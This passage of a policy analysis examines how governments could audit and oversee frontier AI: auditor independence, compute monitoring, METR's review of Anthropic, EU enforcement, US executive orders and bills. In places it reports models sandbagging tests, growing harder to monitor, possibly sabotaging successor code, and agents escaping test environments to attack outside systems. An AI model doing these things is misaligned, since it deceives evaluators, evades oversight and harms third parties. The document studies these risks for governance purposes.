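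The administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is responsible for following up. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force plans a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks.

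The group's leaders have told companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". But they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, and in November ABC News noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The accord could still be valuable if it gets auditors into six companies one year before Illinois requires them, but for now its effect depends largely on the companies.

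### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, and the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed how badly auditors can fail when a few large clients provide most of their income. Fixing the fee in advance, so that it doesn't depend on the findings, helps a little, but the auditor may still want the developer's business next year.

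Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, which has only about a dozen developers. If a firm audited only those developers and charged them all the same, it would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. One firm would then audit most of the industry, leaving little room for competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could also earn money from clients other than frontier developers.

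They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, stop selling consulting to the companies they audit, and wait before taking a job at one. At level 3 and above, someone other than the developer should pay the auditor. A state could, for example, charge every large developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. This would be better than disclosure alone because the developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

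### Too few qualified people

A good audit team needs to understand AI, computer security, company governance and often biology or chemistry. Many people with the right AI experience have worked for a frontier developer and own shares in it. This creates a conflict of interest, but excluding them would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor own no shares directly in the company and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. A recent employee could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. The lead auditor could also hire specialist firms, including the many that already test computer security, and take responsibility for the whole audit. An accreditation scheme would show which auditors are competent, and legal protection for careful, good-faith testing could attract more of them.

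Governments could do the audits themselves, but most find it hard to recruit and keep enough experts. CAISI's trouble keeping a director fits this pattern. Its whole budget would pay for only ten level 2 audits a year at $1 million each, though Britain's much larger budget suggests a government can do better if it chooses to.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, which they expect to prevent any one institution from having too much power over AI. Their precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect financial auditors and punish bad ones. But supervision has to be demanding. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, American regulators had let Boeing certify too much of its own work.

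### Short testing windows

Outside testers often have only a few weeks with a model. The federal government's voluntary access, for instance, begins at most 30 days before release. A dangerous ability that appears only occasionally is easy to miss in that time.

Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult attack in 2% of attempts, and testers have time for 30 attempts. The chance that they see no success at all is

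0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%.

A criminal who makes 200 attempts after release has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. More computing power could reduce this problem by letting testers run many attempts at once. It would not give them more time to invent better ways of using the model, which can matter as much as the number of attempts.

A level 2 audit takes months, so it has to begin while the developer is still training the model or run continuously across several models. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as a particular model version and set of filters. If the company changed these significantly, the certificate would lapse or go under review. Experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger this. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, a certificate may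 no longer describe the product in use.

### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what outsiders see, because a leak could help a competitor and stolen model parameters could help a criminal or a hostile government. Auditors can reduce these risks by working at the company's offices or on its monitored computers.

Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that lets an auditor test a model without copying it and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

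Under standard contracts, auditors would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a shorter version. The public version should include the scope of the audit, the assurance level and the auditor's reservations. Standard contracts would also stop companies from shopping around for an auditor who accepts weak terms. OpenAI has taken a first step by publishing excerpts from its agreements with outside testers.

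Government secrecy is harder to defend when it extends to the rules for testing. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

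Test questions about weapons should stay secret, because they could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. It would be much less risky to publish which models the government tested, for how long and with what access. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a government test was thorough.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Some models, including GPT-6 Astra, can deliberately score low on a test, which is called sandbagging. A model may also score misleadingly high because its developer trained it on the test questions.

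Better access helps with both problems. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep an auditor's questions or train on them. The auditor can hide distinctive text among the questions and later check whether the model has learned it. At level 2, the auditor would also use information from inside the model to look for sandbagging, and compare statistical patterns in the tested model's answers with those in the public version's answers to check that they are the same model.

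Britain's AI Security Institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). In December it reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. More access to a company's records would not fully solve this, because an honest developer may not know that its model is hiding something. Even a level 3 audit could miss a flaw in the industry's safety methods if no one in the industry has noticed it.

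## How can training and internal use be monitored?

Frontier developers use their best models internally before release, and they never release some of them. Rules that apply at release, such as California's required report on each new model, therefore come too late for many risks. In the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, for example, a spy could have stolen the model, or the model could have put hidden flaws into the code for its successor.

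Public releases also distort the picture of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace apart from one jump at Mythos Preview. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Adding the latest internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's recent rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

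### Notice of large training runs

The EU requires providers to notify the Commission about models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and this duty can apply before training ends. California has no equivalent, and New York's register will list companies but not their training runs.

President Biden's executive order also required reports on large computing clusters, meaning those capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with very fast connections between the chips. At full speed, such a cluster reaches the American compute threshold in

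10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. To hide a frontier training run, a developer would have had to hide the cluster too, or accept a much slower run on a smaller one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, treats the order as evidence that governments can administer such reports. But nobody learned how accurate they would be if a company tried to cheat.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would first require simple notice of a frontier training run, and later a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the one nuclear operators must provide for a power plant. Belfield expected the burden to be small because only a few companies could afford frontier runs, and each did only one or two a year, which it already planned carefully. That expectation holds less well now that developers do so much training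 after the main run. A law would have to specify which later stages need their own notice.

Notice also depends on the developer's honesty. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and none has set up an independent way to check them.

### What cloud companies could report

A company that rents out AI chips already knows who pays for them and for how long. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related tools by how close they are to practical use. Five of them monitor computing directly:

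| Tool | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Type of chip, hours used, network traffic | Each company sees only its own customers | Usable now |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job is training or something else | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate evasion | Usable now if customers cooperate |
| Electricity meters | Large, steady power use | Climate simulations can look the same | Usable now as a rough check |
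| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips and why | A customer can go to several companies | Near-term |
| Operation counters on chips | How much computing a chip has done | No working prototype | Needs research |

The recognition software correctly identified AI training 95% of the time, across ten kinds of model. This is less impressive than it sounds if training jobs are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 100 are AI training. If the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will catch 95 training jobs, but it will also flag

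5% × 9,900 = 495

other jobs. More than four-fifths of its warnings would be false. A regulator could avoid most of these by checking only customers who have used enough chips to approach a legal threshold.

Splitting a training run between cloud companies is a more serious problem. A developer that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations could rent a quarter of the chips from each of four companies. Each company would record 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the American threshold. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the first warning came at 25%, all four companies would send one, and a regulator could combine them. Splitting the run would also make it less efficient, because chips in different data centres exchange data more slowly.

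Reports from cloud providers don't provide an independent check when a developer owns its chips. Google trains models in its own data centres, so a report from its cloud business would only be Google confirming its own figures. An outside check would need inspectors, or chips that record how they are used.

### Chips that keep their own records

Nvidia's H100 chips already count the operations they perform. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. The counters could help a regulator supervise companies that cooperate, but a company determined to cheat could probably falsify the numbers.

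Engineers have proposed two sturdier designs. One puts a small guard processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. The other spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which disables part of it once a licensed allowance runs out. Space is not the obstacle, since 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

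Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips with monitoring features, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. If work started in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then many more companies may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder for governments to require the features everywhere. Ansari also thinks regulators should accept chips that reveal tampering rather than wait for tamper-proof ones.

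Belfield describes a method that depends less on counting. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle or doing declared work. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run, and an inspector can visit. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation.

All these tools measure how much computing a developer uses. They can't show what the finished model is able to do or what the staff use it for.

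### Rules on internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of these risks to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

Three months between summaries is long enough for a developer to give a new model to its staff and announce it publicly before the next summary is due. This could have happened with Mythos Preview if its developer had sent summaries at the end of January and the end of April. The office also receives only a summary, so officials can't see whether the underlying assessment was any good.

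The EU's rules seem to reach further. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Ansari cites research by Pistillo which concludes that the Act covers AI systems used internally, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how to apply the duties to internal use.

The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, contain a potentially important exception. Under it, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If a developer used an unreleased model to write the training code for its next product, it could call this internal research, but the Commission could answer that the product would not exist without that work.

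### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of internal use so far was voluntary. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's list of what it received, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes test scores for internal models, figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about 15 staff interviews. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

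METR studied Anthropic's records and people, so its review was much closer to an audit than to a test. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to tasks with a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

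| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1–2.9× |
| The analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

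In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That may be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the arithmetic. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Training compute contributes to progress too, and it is not growing any faster, so researchers would have to find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. But they also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. The company would then need the equivalent of

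2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

as much research labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The result is close to what the staff reported, but it rests on a very simple formula, and the staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program.

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Cotra notes that the redacted material included METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so readers can't judge how long the acceleration is likely to last.

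METR secured in advance the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed something and to say whether it mattered to the conclusions. Without this right, the public might have thought the benchmark figures were all the evidence.

METR also criticised Anthropic's account. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR had read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public statement was accurate but didn't show how close the figure was to 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

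METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report had not adequately supported its conclusion about these risks, partly because it relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

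### Anthropic's statement about its threshold

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had to tell investors about serious risks because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer with the same evidence but no plan to sell shares could have kept quiet.

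SB 53 would not obviously have required the announcement either, because faster research is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, even if it makes a catastrophe more likely.

Anthropic can meet the threshold without having observed a doubling in the pace of progress, if it expects one and thinks the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold. The two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

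It makes sense to count expectations of faster progress, because by the time benchmark scores show a speed-up, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. If a company with all the data can miss one, a state office that gets a quarterly summary is unlikely to catch it. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has not revealed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

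Anthropic's policy for this situation includes a plan it calls "eyes on everything", under which the company would record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. This could produce the records a regulator would need, but SB 53 gives no regulator a right to them. Anthropic says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

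### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which agents got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. To prevent these incidents, someone had to be watching what the agents did, in time to stop them. A report on chips or training runs would not have prevented the incidents, because the companies had already trained the models and the tests were routine.

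Outside researchers can check how well a company's monitoring works. METR has tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents. Both companies agreed to this work, but they could have refused.

The European Commission is looking into the incidents. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as December.

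Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these tests because it exempts research and testing before release. Article 2 makes an exception to that exemption for testing "in real world conditions", and agents that break into a working company network are operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, and the developers had meant to keep their agents inside, so the exception doesn't fit an accident very well.

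The Commission has a better argument when a model was already on sale, because the exemption covers only activity before that point. It can also cite the duty to reduce risks from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The hardest case is an unreleased model that escapes from a test. If the exemption covers it, a developer could keep its most dangerous experiments outside the Act by finishing them before release, although computer-crime law would still apply.

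### Secrecy, security and surveillance

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason not to publish them, and anyone worried about the speed of AI progress should also want methods for speeding it up to stay secret.

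Anthropic showed the details to METR, a private organisation, without publishing them, so the wish to keep them from the public is a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company and read the full report. Any law that tried to limit the pace of AI progress would have to give regulators at least that much access.

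The more data a government collects about AI training, the more a spy can steal from one place. A national register of training runs could reveal where the largest clusters are and which company is about to pull ahead. The government could reduce this danger by collecting only totals and dates, and sending inspectors to read everything else at the company. But data kept at the company could also be stolen. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Companies may have improved since then.

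Critics of SB 1047 called its cloud-monitoring rule surveillance, and the worry is reasonable if the state watches everyone who rents a chip. Counting chip-hours above a high threshold is much less intrusive. Suppose a university runs 500 A100 chips at full speed for 30 days. It uses

500 × 312 × 10¹² × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations,

or 0.4% of the American threshold, so a system that issued its first warning at 25% would never report it. Identity checks and recognition software would affect many more customers unless the law limited them in the same way.

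Internal monitoring is intrusive because the records include researchers' ideas, conversations and mistakes. If officials could read them freely, staff might stop writing down their doubts about a model's safety, which are what inspectors most need to see. A law could leave the full records with the company and let inspectors open them only after an incident or as part of a defined audit.

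## Who can block a model, and under what law?

An inspector who finds a dangerous ability in a developer's records can do little unless some official has the legal power to act. Governments can have four main powers over a model, from weakest to strongest:

| Power | What the government can do | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Test the model if the developer agrees | The developer can release the model |
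| Power to demand information | Order the developer to provide documents or access, and punish a refusal | The developer can release the model |
| Emergency halt | Order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model | The model stays available |
| Prior approval, or licensing | Refuse permission to release the model, or even to train it | The model stays off the market |

The largest step is from an emergency halt to licensing, because the developer then has to show that a model is safe enough, instead of officials having to show that it is dangerous. An overworked regulator will let some dangerous models through if it can only halt them, and will delay harmless ones if it has to license them.

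The EU can demand information and order a model off the market. In the United States, the state frontier laws rely on disclosure, audits and fines. Officially, the federal government gets access to models only when developers agree, but in June 2026 it used export law to get something close to prior approval.

### The EU's enforcement powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four powers:

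1. **Information.** Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand technical access, including to source code.
3. **Restriction.** Under Article 93, it can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
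4. **Fines.** Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The word "request" in Article 93 is misleading, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores the request. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is

3% × €20 billion = €600 million,

compared with $1 million per violation in California. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

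Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also negotiate first and make a developer's promises legally binding. It will probably do this in most cases, since a developer would rather add a safeguard than lose the European market.

A developer must notify the Commission about a very large model but can release it without waiting for an answer, so these rules are not a licensing system. The Act describes no separate emergency procedure for models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's inquiry into the OpenAI and Anthropic breakouts may be the first real test of these powers.

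### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but held back because he worried that it would hurt American competitiveness. He signed a similar version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the process:

- Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities.
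- The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- The developer of a covered model can give the government access up to 30 days before release. It can also share the model early with selected operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can fix their weaknesses.

Developers can also ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order says it creates no licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

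President Biden's order required companies only to notify the government of large training runs and share test results. Under the new order, the government asks companies to hand over the model itself. The new order also covers fewer kinds of risk, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

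A secret benchmark is harder to game, but a company cannot predict whether its next model will count as a frontier model. With a compute threshold, the company would know in advance.

Trump could not have gone much further by executive order alone. According to Just Security, a mandatory permit system would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress, and the courts would quickly have blocked it without that authority.

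### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing export control statute to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and its version for the general public, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. According to PYMNTS, the White House imposed the measure before it had implemented the executive order.

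Export controls can restrict what a company shares with foreign citizens inside the United States. A company that cannot check every user's citizenship may therefore have to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans.

Export law lets the government act quickly. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, although a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

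But Congress wrote the law to control what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. It does not set out how safe a model must be before Americans can use it, or what a developer should do to get a model back on the market. A company that sold a dangerous model only to verified American citizens might not need an export licence.

Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI had confirmed that it would initially limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said it did this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

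In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic or adopting a policy for the whole industry. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggested a wider policy.

### Why critics call this licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". The case for the term is that, in practice, a developer shows its model to the government, officials decide who may use it, and the developer waits for their agreement before a full release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only" and argues that the decision on GPT-5.6 formalised government approval.

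OpenAI may have had the legal right to refuse, but refusing would have been risky because its main competitor had just lost its two best models for an unknown period. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says these events confirmed a prediction that the order would amount to an involuntary approval system.

The system lacks most of what makes ordinary licensing tolerable. A company applying for a drug licence knows what evidence to supply and roughly when it will get an answer, and it can appeal. Conner points out that it is unclear even what the AI framework covers and who can see it. It is also unclear whether a company may share its model with foreign governments, which matters for testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

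Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to President Biden, called the Trump administration's approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in comments to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. He thought the administration had overreacted to predictable problems because it had dismissed the risks and had not hired the experts it needed. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* likewise describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

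The public evidence covers only two companies over about four weeks. Because the framework is still secret, outsiders can't tell whether it repeats the June practice or replaces it with a more orderly process. In August, a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) argues that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute and that clear standards would still let the government act quickly against real dangers.

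### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The July bill sorted developers into three groups, which *Congress moves at tech pace* sets out:

- A **frontier developer** has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
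- A **large** developer also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. It needs a safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit.
- A **very large** developer has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess it continuously. Only about five companies qualify.

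The bill set the revenue minimum for a large developer at a tenth of California's, so it would have covered many well-funded companies that had only begun to sell products. But a start-up with no revenue would have been exempt from the audit, however capable its model was.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have overseen the system. This official would have had 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and on licensing the verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also have issued emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only by the developer's own staff, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

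Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and other members have proposed two stronger ones. The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan House discussion draft published on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed a day later, according to a press release on Targeted News Service. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

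| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The developer needs government approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | The government can refuse approval | The government can block dangerous models |
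| Direct limits on capability growth | The regulator can require them | None | None |

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff could use it. If the bill had been law in February, Anthropic could not have given Mythos Preview to its employees before a government test. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability would probably have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and it would give developers a financial reason to contain their tests properly.

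Most unusually, the bill would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how fast the company increases the inputs to developing them, such as computing power. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on computing power and on capability would both be hard to set. Computing power is easier to measure, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a limit on compute alone could have missed it. A limit on capability would be only as reliable as the tests it relies on, and developers would have a reason to make their models score badly.

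Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though its emergency halting powers would begin almost at once. In July, the AI Security Institute found that the cyber skills of open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, open-weight models could catch up with the frontier of the day at least twice in those 18 months.

No bill has much time left in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

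### When could officials order a halt?

People who disagree about much else now support a power to halt AI models. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to build the technical means to do so. Otherwise, a company could be unable to carry out an order, for instance because it had not kept track of where its agents were running.

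Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar are discussing a similar power. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, the government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

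How a law defines the danger that lets officials block a model could decide whether they ever use that power. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, describes its emergency authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was more specific. It would let the government block a model that posed a risk much like those SB 53 covers, such as a cyberattack that killed or injured more than 50 people, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

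A specific trigger protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it may be hard to meet. If testers found that a model could break into hospital networks, officials might have to explain how an attack would injure more than 50 people to meet Anthropic's standard, and the developer's lawyers could dispute each step. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. That could happen if courts read a narrow new power as a limit on the government's broader existing ones. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

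The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan under which a verifier could find a product too dangerous to release, and a state or federal attorney general could then ask a court to block it. A judge is harder for a president to pressure than a cabinet secretary is, but a court hearing could come too late to stop an AI agent that is already attacking a hospital. A law could let the secretary order a halt for a week or two and require a court's approval to extend it.

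### Should a frontier model need a licence?

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the United States should vet frontier models before they reach the public, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology. The comparison with cars only partly holds, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The government tests some of those vehicles and can order recalls. Medicines are therefore the real precedent for licensing, while cars are a better precedent for binding standards backed by a government power to halt a product.

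The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block a new medicine at two points. A company has to submit its plans 30 days before it first tests the drug on people, and it can start after that unless the agency objects. It later needs the FDA's explicit approval to sell the drug, based largely on clinical trials. Because the FDA can refuse, a badly designed trial may earn a company nothing, which gives companies a strong reason to run good ones.

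SB 53 lets a developer publish a weak assessment and release its model anyway. Frontier AI law needs to give developers an incentive to produce stronger assessments, and licensing would do this by requiring them to persuade a regulator before release.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for studying the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy would suit frontier AI badly, for several reasons:

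- The product is hard to define, because a drug is a fixed substance and a model is not.
- The harms are deeply uncertain. Regulators may not know what could go wrong, let alone how likely it is.
- Risks can spread from one model or user to others, whereas most side effects of a drug stay with the patient.
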